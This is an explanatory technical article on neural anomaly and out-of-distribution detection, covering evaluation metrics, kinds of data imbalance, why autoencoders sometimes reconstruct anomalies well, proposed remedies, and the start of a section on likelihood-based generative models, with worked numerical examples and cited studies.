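# Neural anomaly and out-of-distribution detection, and its failures on imbalanced data

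## What counts as an anomaly, and how is a detector judged?

Anomaly detection is the task of identifying inputs that depart from normal data. Banks use it to detect card fraud, and factories use it to find damaged parts. It is also used in network security and medical diagnosis. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) traces formal definitions of "discordant observations" back to the nineteenth century. Neural networks are a more recent approach, and they matter most for images, sound and text, where nobody can define normal by hand.

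Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which is closely related to anomaly detection, developed around image classifiers from 2016 onwards. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and it labelled the noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%. OOD detection tries to catch such inputs before anyone acts on the classifier's answer.

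The two fields share many methods but use different vocabulary, as one example shows.

### A letter, a smudge and an unusual 7

A network can be trained to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. An input is in-distribution for this network if it comes from the same source as those images.

Suppose someone shows the network a letter A. The letter comes from a different source and belongs to none of the ten classes, so it is an OOD input under almost any definition. Researchers call the appearance of new classes a semantic shift. Hendrycks and Gimpel ran this test with printed characters from the notMNIST dataset, and the network's average confidence in its (necessarily wrong) answers was 92%.

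A smudged 3 is still a 3, and a good digit reader should read it. This is an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the correct labels stay the same. Researchers have changed their minds about whether a detector should flag such images. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), the first OOD work to consider covariate shift counted them all as out-of-distribution, and later work reversed this on the grounds that a model should cope with changed appearances. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) took the later view in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their digit benchmark counts 26,032 house numbers from street photographs and 9,298 digits from another handwriting collection as in-distribution, although they look quite unlike MNIST, and counts notMNIST as OOD. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) covers both the standard test, which leaves out covariate-shifted images,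 and the "full-spectrum" test, which counts them as in-distribution.

In other settings, a change in surface appearance does count as an anomaly. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat pen marks on photographs of skin lesions as OOD because the marks make the diagnostic network less accurate. They set no fixed boundary for what counts as OOD, since anyone who could define it in advance would already have a perfect detector. On a production line, an inspector wants to detect a scratch on a metal nut even though the object is still a metal nut. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call such surface changes sensory anomalies, as opposed to semantic ones.

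The unusual 7 has a horizontal bar through its stem. Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi (2019), in *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, went through the MNIST training set and counted 802 barred sevens among 6,265, or 13%. A barred 7 is in-distribution by any reasonable standard, since it has the right source and a valid class. It is merely uncommon. Yet a popular formal definition could still make it an anomaly. That definition rests on probability density, a function that is high where data points crowd together and low where they are sparse. Ruff and colleagues write the set of anomalies as

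A = { x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ },

where p⁺ is the density of normal data and τ is a cut-off. With τ high enough, barred sevens fall into A. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the same point from the other side: an input in a thinly populated region of the training data need not mean that any shift has occurred.

"OOD" refers to where an input came from, and low density refers to how common it is. "Anomaly" is best kept for an input that the user wants flagged because it departs from normal data. The letter probably qualifies, and the barred 7 probably does not. Whether the smudge qualifies depends on the job and can't be determined from the image alone.

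"Novelty" has the least settled meaning of these terms. In an example from Ruff and colleagues where cats are the normal data, a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty, because the normal data have changed. Barred sevens would likewise be a novelty if people had started writing them only after MNIST was complete. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) instead bases the distinction on whether the training data are known to be clean. Yang, Zhou and colleagues base it partly on attitude, since people keep novelties for further learning and treat anomalies as faults or fraud. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) notes that some studies use all these terms interchangeably. Ruff and colleagues do so deliberately, because the methods are essentially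 the same.

Large pretrained models have also strained the definition of OOD. CLIP was trained on a very large set of captioned images, which very likely includes many examples of the letter A. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore reports a different test for such models, under which an input is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named. If the user names only the digits 0 to 9, the letter A is still OOD.

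### Learn a score, then set a threshold

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. These are arranged in layers, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. Training adjusts the parameters to make a measure of error, called the loss, as small as possible.

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class. The softmax function takes the exponential of each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. For example, raw outputs of 5, 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of about 94%. Because all the probability is divided among the known classes, none is left for "none of these". A digit classifier can therefore assign a high probability to 4 when given a letter A that looks somewhat like a 4 and nothing like the other digits.

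An autoencoder works without classes. Its encoder compresses the input into a short code, and its decoder produces an approximation of the input from that code. The space of possible codes is called the latent space, and the distance between the input and its approximation is called the reconstruction error.

Each of these models can produce an anomaly score, a number meant to be higher for more anomalous inputs. The score might be the reconstruction error, the negative logarithm of an estimated density, or one minus the highest softmax probability. Only the ordering of the scores matters at this stage. Ruff and colleagues point out that a density and its logarithm rank inputs identically, so either can be used.

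A detector uses a threshold to turn anomaly scores into decisions. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The developer first trains the scoring function by minimising a loss on the training data, then uses inputs held back from training to pick a threshold that keeps false alarms down to a chosen level. For example, if the target is to wrongly flag no more than 5% of normal inputs and there are 1,000 held-back normal images, the developer sorts their scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 950th, which leaves 50 above it. Any later input that scores above the threshold triggers an alarm.

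A large part of this method's appeal is that it sets the threshold without any examples of anomalies. But there is no way to tell from normal data alone how many anomalies the threshold will miss. Where a miss could cause serious harm, as in medical diagnosis, it may be worth lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. In a monitoring system that handles large amounts of data, false alarms may be the bigger problem.

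### What the training data contain

Detectors also differ in the data available to train them. In normal-only training, every example is normal. In other cases, the data is unlabelled and may contain some anomalies. Ruff and colleagues describe such data as a mixture of (1 − η) parts normal data and η parts anomalies, where η is the contamination rate. The higher the contamination rate, the more the model learns to treat as normal examples it should flag.

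Sometimes the training data also includes labelled anomalies, but usually not many, because machines seldom fail and experts' time is expensive. An anomaly is called known if its kind is present and labelled in the training data, and unknown if its kind is absent. Because "anomalous" covers everything that is not normal, the labelled anomalies rarely represent everything that could go wrong, as Ruff and colleagues observe. If they did, the task would reduce to ordinary classification.

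The names for these situations are easy to misread, especially "semi-supervised". Ye and colleagues use it for training on normal examples only, as do Piciarelli, Mishra and Foresti (2019) in *Image anomaly detection with capsule networks and imbalanced datasets*. Ruff and colleagues call that usage "confusing terminology" and use the word for training on a mix of unlabelled and labelled examples.

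| Training data | Ye and colleagues | Piciarelli and colleagues | Ruff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal only | semi-supervised | semi-supervised | in effect unsupervised |
| Unlabelled, perhaps with anomalies | no term given | unsupervised | unsupervised |
| Normal plus some labelled anomalies | supervised | fully supervised | semi-supervised if most data are unlabelled, supervised if all are labelled |

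Two "semi-supervised" detectors may therefore have been trained on quite different information, so comparing their scores can be unfair even if neither paper contains an error. It is safer to check what each detector was trained on than to rely on the term.

### Scoring the detector

Once there is a threshold, three ratios describe how well the detector does:

- recall, or the true positive rate: flagged anomalies divided by all anomalies
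- false positive rate: flagged normal inputs divided by all normal inputs
- precision: flagged anomalies divided by everything flagged

Accuracy is a poor way to judge a detector when anomalies are rare. If one input in a hundred is an anomaly, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

Suppose a detector gives three anomalies the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four normal inputs the scores 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.6, it flags the inputs that scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Recall is 2/3, the false positive rate is 1/4 and precision is 2/3. All three can change with the threshold, which makes it awkward to compare detectors this way.

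AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, with ties counting as half. For example, three anomalies and four normal inputs make twelve pairs. The anomaly at 0.9 scores higher than all four normal inputs, the one at 0.7 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two. The anomaly therefore scores higher in nine of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

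AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each anomaly in the ranking, here 1, 2/3 and 3/5, which gives about 0.76. This is close to the AUROC, but the two measures have different baselines. Chance level for AUPR is roughly the share of positives in the test set, here 3/7 or about 0.43, so an AUPR means little unless that share is reported with it.

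FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%. With only three anomalies, the detector has to flag all of them to reach 95% recall. This lowers the threshold to just below 0.4, which puts two of the four normal inputs above it, so FPR95 is 50%.

Papers define FPR95 in two ways. The calculation above treats anomalies as the positive class. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, treats in-distribution inputs as positive, and so do Yang, Zhou and Liu. FPR95 is then the share of anomalies that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal inputs. On the toy data, it has to accept all four normal inputs, which score up to 0.8, and so it also accepts two of the three anomalies. This makes FPR95 67% instead of 50%, although the scores are identical. AUPR also changes, from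 0.76 to 0.85. AUROC stays the same because reversing both the scores and the labels leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in the literature, along with papers that never state which one they follow.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' larger criticism is that benchmarks commonly evaluate each OOD dataset separately, so even a metric with a "fixed" threshold may use a different one for each dataset. A deployed detector has to use a single threshold. They tested ODIN this way on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They set the threshold once, at a false positive rate of 5% (with OOD inputs as positive), and used it for every OOD dataset. ODIN missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, 11.4% of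 those from the scene collection LSUN and 50.9% of the street-photograph house numbers. Its AUROC on the house numbers was still 89.9%, which looks respectable. At the same false positive rate, a second detector, SNGP, missed only 5% of the house numbers but 14.1% of Tiny ImageNet.

### Three things called imbalance

Papers on this subject often describe their data as imbalanced, and they can mean any of three unrelated things.

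One problem is that the training data contains many normal examples but few anomalies. Piciarelli and colleagues studied this by treating one MNIST digit as normal and adding the other nine as labelled anomalies, in amounts of 10% or 1%.

Imbalance can also occur within the normal data. Long-tailed data have a few head classes with many examples and many tail classes with few. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, so if these have 5,000 and 50 images, the ratio is 100. Labelled anomalies are not part of this calculation. A detector may mistake a rare but legitimate class for an anomaly. Class counts can also hide imbalance within a class. MNIST has similar numbers of training fours (5,842) and sevens (6,265), but only 377 of the fours have the closed, triangular form. Paterson and colleagues scored each test digit by how closely the network's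 internal activity resembled its activity on the training images. The network misclassified 11.2% of the 356 digits with outlying low scores, compared with 0.9% of the whole test set.

The last is how rare anomalies are in use, or in the test set that stands in for use. The usual measure is the anomaly rate, the share of anomalies in a dataset. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, list test sets with rates from 0.19%, in an archive of time series, to 90%, in CIFAR-10 when one class is treated as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The rate can also differ within one dataset. In MVTec, a collection of photographs for industrial inspection, 73% of the test images show a defect, but only 3.3% of the pixels do. As the anomaly rate falls, so does precision, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the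 same.

Each of these imbalances can occur without the others. A factory that trains its detector only on good parts doesn't need labelled anomalies, but it may still have a rarely ordered part that triggers false alarms, and faults that occur once in ten thousand parts. In Piciarelli and colleagues' experiments, anomalies were scarce in training but plentiful in the test set. Their accuracy figures are therefore evidence about learning from few examples, but they don't indicate how many false alarms a production line would have for each real fault.

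## How does an autoencoder learn what is normal, and why does it sometimes reproduce anomalies?

An autoencoder's encoder turns an input of n numbers, such as the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, into a code of d numbers, where d is usually much smaller than n. The narrow layer that holds the code is the bottleneck. The usual anomaly score is the mean squared error between the input x and the decoder's output x̂:

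L(x, x̂) = (1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

Training adjusts the network to make this error small on normal examples. A short code can't store every pixel, so the network has to rely on what normal examples have in common. For instance, healthy chest X-rays all show ribs in roughly the same arrangement, so the code only has to record how one patient's ribs differ from the average.

The method assumes that a network trained this way will reconstruct anomalies badly. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) describe the ideal case in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*. They treat an abnormal scan as a healthy scan plus a lesion. An ideal autoencoder would return the healthy version, so subtracting the output from the input would leave only the lesion. But the training loss measures only how well the network copies normal images, not what it does with a lesion.

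Autoencoders sometimes reconstruct anomalies well, despite being trained only on normal data. In *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained an autoencoder only on images of the digit 5, yet it reproduced a 9 as a 9. Another of their autoencoders, trained only on pedestrians, reconstructed a vehicle and a bicycle well in surveillance footage of a pavement. They suggest that anomalies often share small parts, such as edges, with normal images, so a network that can reconstruct those parts can also reconstruct the anomaly.

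### A distant point with zero error

The simplest failure can occur in just two dimensions. Suppose the normal points lie on the line x₁ = x₂, between (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the code is a single number. The encoder can average the two coordinates, and the decoder can output that average for both coordinates. The autoencoder then reproduces every normal point exactly.

The autoencoder encodes the point (1, 0) as 0.5 and reconstructs it as (0.5, 0.5), with a mean squared error of (0.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.25. It encodes (100, 100) as 100 and reconstructs it exactly, with an error of zero. The detector therefore ranks (1, 0) as more anomalous, even though (1, 0) is only 0.7 units from the nearest normal point and (100, 100) is about 140 units away.

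Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, show that this happens in any number of dimensions, building on a result from 1988. They start with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the d perpendicular directions along which the training data vary most. Let V be the matrix whose columns are these directions, each of length one. After subtracting the mean of the data, PCA reconstructs a point x as xVVᵀ. Now take any point of the form a = cVᵀ, where c is any list of d numbers. Because VᵀV is the identity matrix,

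aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a.

The error is zero no matter how large c is. Starting at the outer edge of the data and moving outwards along these directions eventually leads far from every training point.

A linear autoencoder has the same problem. However many layers it has, they multiply together into one matrix. At its best solution, the encoder is VC, for some invertible matrix C, and the decoder is C⁻¹Vᵀ, so the Cs cancel and leave VVᵀ again. In both cases, the reconstruction error measures the distance to an infinite flat surface, but the normal data occupy only part of it. An anomaly elsewhere on that surface is therefore reconstructed well, which Bouman and Heskes call out-of-bounds reconstruction.

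### What activation functions change

Practical autoencoders are nonlinear because they apply an activation function between layers. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive numbers unchanged. A ReLU network therefore computes a function made of linear pieces joined together. In the example above, a ReLU network can add a constant that keeps every normal code positive. All the normal points then fall within one linear piece, which also contains (100, 100).

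For larger networks, Bouman and Heskes offer an intuition instead of a proof. Beyond the edge of the training data, there may be no more units to switch on or off, so the last linear piece continues. Their experiments on two-dimensional data fit this. They trained a small ReLU network on 100 points from a single cluster and found an area well outside the cluster where the error was lower than in much of the cluster. With two clusters, there was also a low-error area in the gap between them. A much larger network, trained on points along a curve, still accurately reconstructed points outside the range of the training data.

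The sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and flattens out for large inputs, so its output can't keep growing with the input. On the single cluster, a sigmoid network's low-error region ended about where the data did. On two clusters, a strip between them still had lower error than many normal points. Sigmoids also make deep networks hard to train, because their flat regions give the earlier layers very little signal to learn from.

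### Searching for blind spots in MNIST

Image autoencoders often use ReLU in the inner layers and a sigmoid at the output, which keeps each pixel between 0 and 1. Bouman and Heskes trained one on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. They gave it a code of two numbers so they could draw the whole latent space as a map. They decoded each point on the map into an image, passed the image back through the autoencoder and recorded the reconstruction error.

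The autoencoder has a region of very low error near the code (−4.2, −5.2), outside the range of the training digits. The decoded image shares strokes with the training digits but does not look like any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal digit was 8.47. (These are presumably sums over pixels, since a mean could not exceed 1.) Any threshold that flagged this image would also flag every normal digit.

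A second network, trained on 0s and 1s, failed to detect anomalies in a small region where the two classes meet. An image from this region mixes features of a 0 and a 1. Its reconstruction error was 0.022, while the lowest error for normal digits was 1.61.

Low error in a sparse region is sometimes correct. The same network had another low-error area at the edge of the 1s, and it decoded to a 1 drawn on a diagonal. Like the barred 7, this digit is unusual but valid, so a user would want the detector to accept it.

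Bouman and Heskes did not find blind spots every time. Whether one was easy to find depended on which digits they used and on the random seed that set the network's starting parameters. Some blind spots disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Someone who has only normal data cannot tell from the training error whether a network has blind spots, so Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for them before relying on a detector. A grid search is enough for a two-number code. For longer codes, they suggest a search that follows the gradient of the error.

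Bouman and Heskes constructed these anomalies by looking for codes with low error and decoding them. That proves blind spots exist, and an attacker might exploit them, but it does not show how often ordinary anomalies fall into one. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*. They rebuilt the autoencoder for the digits 4, 5 and 7 and tested it with the other seven digits as anomalies. Its AUROC was 0.866.

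The results behind that figure vary widely by digit. Yamaç and colleagues also tested an improved two-stage detector, described below, at a false positive rate of about 5%. It flagged about 98% of the 2s but only 13% of the 9s, though the 9s were ordinary digits that nobody had constructed to evade detection. A 9 can differ from a 4 or a 7 by just a few pixels, so redrawing it as one of them probably leaves little error.

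### Does the network just copy its input?

*A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) gives another explanation, called the "identical shortcut". A network that copies every input exactly has no training error, but it also copies anomalies. For example, a single layer that multiplies its input by a square matrix w and adds a constant b has zero error if w is the identity matrix and b is zero.

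For their main evidence, You et al. trained networks on all 15 product categories of the MVTec industrial photographs at once. The networks reconstructed features from a pretrained image model instead of raw pixels. As training continued, the AUROC rose to a peak and then dropped sharply, even though the training error kept shrinking. When they trained a separate network for each category, performance kept improving as the error fell. You et al. conclude that modelling many categories together is hard enough to make copying the input the easier solution.

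Cai and colleagues reply that a narrow bottleneck rules out exact copying. They consider a linear bottleneck that turns D features into d numbers and back. To copy every input, its two weight matrices would have to multiply to the D × D identity matrix. That gives D² equations but only 2Dd adjustable weights, and they conclude that copying is impossible if d is less than D/2. In fact, exact copying is impossible whenever d is less than D, because the product has rank at most d and the identity has rank D.

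These arguments are compatible because they are about different networks. The layer that You and colleagues analyse has no bottleneck. Copying does seem to be a problem when the bottleneck is wide. Yamaç and colleagues took a plain autoencoder with a code three quarters the size of the input and trained it on clean photographs. It reconstructed heavily blurred video frames almost as accurately as sharp ones.

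But a network can miss an anomaly without copying everything. The linear autoencoder above copies (100, 100), even though it cannot copy (1, 0). The MNIST networks that Bouman and Heskes tested had two-number codes, far below the limit that Cai and colleagues set, and they still reproduced some anomalies. *Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2024) also distinguishes copying from interference between normal classes. On toy data, adding noise to the inputs during training cured the shortcut when there was one normal class, but with two classes, the training data for each still interfered with the other.

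Narrowing the bottleneck can nevertheless help a great deal. Cai and colleagues trained autoencoders with different code lengths on two sets of chest X-rays and two sets of brain MRI scans, and obtained these AUROCs:

| Code length | RSNA (X-ray) | VinDr-CXR (X-ray) | Brain Tumor (MRI) | BraTS2021 (MRI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
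| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

One explanation for why the best code length differs between datasets is that the code should hold all the information in a normal image and no more. MRI slices vary more than chest X-rays, so they need longer codes. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of detectors for medical images, likewise found that the best length tends to be greater where normal images vary more.

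The code length is hard to choose in advance. Cai and colleagues chose theirs by looking at detection results, which they acknowledge is undesirable. For X-rays, using normal data alone would favor a code that is too long for detecting anomalies, because longer codes, up to a point, reconstruct normal images better.

### Too broad or too narrow

Yamaç and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for both ends of this table, based on the network's learned range, the set of all outputs it can produce. If the network always returns the point in its range nearest to the input, the reconstruction error is the distance from the input to the range. Enlarging the range can then lower an error but never raise it.

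If there are two normal classes in three-dimensional space, one along the first axis and one along the second, the ideal range contains only those two axes, which Yamaç and colleagues call the union. A linear autoencoder cannot learn this range because the outputs of a linear map always form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The smallest of these that contains both axes is the whole plane through them, called the join. A detector with this range still catches (0, 0, 3), which lies outside the plane. But it has "join blindness", meaning that it gives an error of zero to points in the plane that belong to neither class, such as (5, 5, 0), which is 5 units from each.

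A range can also be too small. With a one-number code, a linear autoencoder can produce only a single line, so it must reconstruct at least one of the two classes badly. When classes have some directions of variation in common, a short code tends to keep those and lose the ones specific to a class. For M equally common classes, a shared direction with variance σ_W² in each class keeps that variance when the classes are pooled. A direction found in only one class has its variance σ_C² divided by M. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, so it keeps the shared ones first if

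σ_W² > σ_C²/M.

This condition becomes easier to satisfy as the number of classes grows. The detector then gives normal inputs high errors because of the features that distinguish their class. Yamaç and colleagues call this "meet preference", after the meet, the set of points shared by all the classes' lines or planes.

They checked the two extremes on toy data with two normal classes:

| Autoencoder | Mean error, normal | Mean error, anomalies | AUROC |
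|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two-number code | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.456 |
| ReLU, two-number code | 0.244 | 1.624 | 1.000 |
| Linear, one-number code | 1.386 | 1.435 | 0.422 |

The first network reconstructs everything well, and the last reconstructs everything badly. Neither can tell the two groups apart.

The theory applies only approximately to real networks, because they do not always return the nearest point in their range. It also explains blind spots between classes better than those far outside the data. Its proofs represent each class locally as an infinite line or plane, so the point (100, 100) in the earlier example would belong to the normal class. Excluding it requires the further assumption that normal data lie within a bounded region.

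### Training against damaged inputs

Since the ordinary loss does nothing to keep the range small, Yamaç and colleagues add a term that does. They take a normal input s and damage it, for instance by pasting a patch of an image in the wrong place. The network receives the damaged version s̃ and produces ŝ. With d as a measure of distance, the extra "push-pull" loss is

d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α·d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃)).

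The first part of the loss pulls the output towards the undamaged original. The second pushes the output away from the damaged input until the distance between the two is α times the size of the damage. Suppose the damage has size 2 and α is 1. A network that copies the damaged input has a loss of 2 from each part, 4 in total, while one that restores the original has a loss of 0. Setting α to 0 removes the second part and leaves a denoising autoencoder, an older design that learns to restore damaged inputs.

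They then freeze the first autoencoder and train a second one on its latent codes, again with the push-pull loss. The first decoder turns the second autoencoder's output back into an image. This can catch anomalies that the first stage misses. In the experiment with 4, 5 and 7 as normal digits, the error in the final image flagged only 12% of the 1s, while the change that the second stage made to the latent code flagged 58%. Many of the reconstructed 1s looked like 7s.

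On those digits, lengthening the code from 2 to 9 numbers raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893. Push-pull training raised it to 0.897 and nesting to 0.909, so the longer code contributed more than either. A denoising autoencoder reached 0.895. The best version, which also hid parts of the images during training and encouraged sparse codes, reached 0.929.

In tests with a single normal class, push-pull training raised the average AUROC on MNIST from 0.947 to 0.994, and nesting added nothing. On CIFAR-10, the two steps together raised it from 0.690 to 0.717. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, both steps together reached 0.689, below the 0.788 that Yamaç and colleagues list for a method based on transforming images. They used validation data that included anomalies to choose α and decide when to stop training, so a developer with only normal data may not be able to match these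 scores.

The largest improvement was on damaged photographs. Averaged over 16 tests with noise, blur, rain and underwater images, the AUROC was 0.504 for the plain autoencoder and 0.941 for the nested one. The training damage included artificial blur and noise but no rain or underwater effects, so some of the detection ability carried over to new kinds of damage. However, the clean images in the rain and underwater tests came from a different, higher-resolution collection, and their finer detail may account for part of the score. The plain autoencoder did better on the lightest blur, at 0.727 against 0.600.

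The theory guarantees separation only from the kinds of damage used in training. The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. The 9s remain a problem because they are too close to the normal digits when compared pixel by pixel.

### Anomalies in the training data

All of these failures can occur even when every training example is normal. Anomalies in the training data make them worse, because training then directly lowers the error on those anomalies. Bouman and Heskes cite several studies in which autoencoders learned to reconstruct anomalies in their training data fairly easily.

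A single extreme anomaly in the training data can be enough for an autoencoder to learn to reproduce it. Take 999 normal points spread evenly along the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and add one anomaly at (100, −100). The squared distances of the normal points from the origin add up to about 666, while the anomaly alone contributes 20,000. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code therefore minimizes its total error by encoding the anomaly's direction. It reconstructs the anomaly exactly and sends every normal point to (0, 0). An anomaly at (1, −1) would contribute only 2, so the network would encode the normal points' direction instead and flag the anomaly. Squared error gives the most influence to the most extreme examples, which are often the ones a user most wants to catch.

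### Memory modules and latent density

Another group of remedies keeps the reconstruction loss and restricts or checks the code. Gong and colleagues introduced the memory-augmented autoencoder, or MemAE, which learns a set of N typical normal codes m₁, …, m_N during training. For a new input, it measures how similar the code is to each stored one and converts the similarities into weights with a softmax. It sets very small weights to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. The decoder then receives the weighted average Σ wᵢmᵢ instead of the original code. When a MemAE trained on 5s receives a 9, it produces a 5.

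This prevents the code from taking extreme values, because a weighted average always lies within the range of the values averaged. If the stored codes in the two-dimensional example run from −1 to 1, the closest possible reconstruction of (100, 100) is (1, 1), with a mean squared error of 9,801. Blind spots between classes are harder to exclude, because an average of a stored 0 and a stored 1 is still a permitted code and might decode to the kind of mixture that Bouman and Heskes found.

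In the original tests, adding memory to an autoencoder raised the AUROC from 0.962 to 0.975 on MNIST, from 0.571 to 0.609 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.917 to 0.941 on one set of surveillance videos. Cai and colleagues had mixed results with medical images. At a code length of 16, MemAE was slightly better than a plain autoencoder on two X-ray datasets and worse on two MRI datasets, including BraTS2021, where its AUROC was 0.639 and the plain autoencoder's was 0.826. A plain autoencoder with the best code length beat MemAE on all four datasets, but this comparison favours the plain autoencoder because Cai and colleagues tuned its code length on the results and left MemAE's at 16. Bouman and Heskes object that memory makes a network harder to train and much worse at reconstructing inputs.

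Latent density models check whether the code itself is unusual. They would easily catch the point (100, 100), because its code is 100 and all the normal codes lie between −1 and 1. A well-known example, DAGMM (Zong and colleagues, 2018), fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the codes and reconstruction errors together. According to *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025), this helps detect anomalies that have low reconstruction errors but lie in sparse regions. Another reason to use the codes, according to *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025), is that reconstruction error does not define a clear boundary around normal data. Some methods therefore use the autoencoder only to learn features and leave the detection to another model.

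DAGMM may improve only slightly on a plain autoencoder. Gong and colleagues compared them on KDDCUP, a dataset of network connections, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. DAGMM scored 0.937, the plain autoencoder 0.934 and MemAE 0.964. Checking the code also can't catch every anomaly, because the encoder gives many different inputs the same code. The mixture of a 0 and a 1 had a very low error and a code right where the two normal classes meet, so neither would have looked suspicious.

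A normalised autoencoder tries to remove the blind spots themselves. It treats the reconstruction error E(x) as defining a probability density,

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Ω,

where Ω is the number that makes the total probability equal one. A region of low error far from the data now takes probability away from the training examples. During training, an algorithm draws samples from p by repeatedly moving points towards lower error and adding some noise. This is much like the search that Bouman and Heskes recommend. Training then lowers the error on real normal data and raises it on the samples, so any blind spot that the samples reach should shrink.

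The CMS Collaboration at CERN (2025), in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, tested this approach on simulated sprays of particles, known as jets. It trained the autoencoders on ordinary jets and looked for ones that might contain dark matter. A standard autoencoder failed because it reconstructed the unusual jets too well. The original normalised autoencoder was prone to unstable training and could still reconstruct outliers. The collaboration changed the training goal to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. This made training stable, and the detector separated many kinds of unusual jet from ordinary ones. The method still relies on a limited number of sampling steps, so it only approximates the density it is meant to learn.

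## Why do generative models find some unfamiliar inputs more likely than familiar ones?

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data well enough to produce new examples like them. The normalised autoencoder is one kind that relies on sampling to approximate its density, while other kinds compute a density exactly or put a bound on it. An input's likelihood is the density that the model gives it, and the simplest way to use it is to flag inputs whose likelihood is low. With images, this sometimes ranks unfamiliar pictures as the most normal.

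### Three ways to compute a likelihood

An autoregressive model treats an image as a sequence of pixel values and predicts each one from those before it. The likelihood of the whole image is the product of the predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

PixelCNN, a well-known example, outputs a probability for every value the next pixel could take, so computing an image's likelihood only requires multiplying the probabilities of its actual pixel values.

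A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder and a decoder, like an ordinary autoencoder, but it treats the code z as random. To generate an image, it draws a code from a bell-shaped distribution p(z), and the decoder turns this into a probability distribution over images. The likelihood of x is the average probability of x over all possible codes. That average is too hard to compute exactly, so training uses a lower bound:

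log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the distribution of codes the encoder produces for x, and E is the average over that distribution. A high first term, like a low reconstruction error, indicates good reconstruction. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same.

A normalising flow uses an invertible function f to turn an image into an equally long list of numbers, z = f(x). Training aims to make z look like a draw from a standard Gaussian, in which every coordinate independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The change-of-variables formula then gives the exact likelihood:

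log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log density of z under the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. Suppose the normal data are single numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The function f(x) = 2x turns them into a standard Gaussian. It stretches an interval of width 0.1 to width 0.2, but both intervals contain the same probability, so the density of x is twice the density of z. At x = 0, it is 2 × 0.399, or about 0.80.

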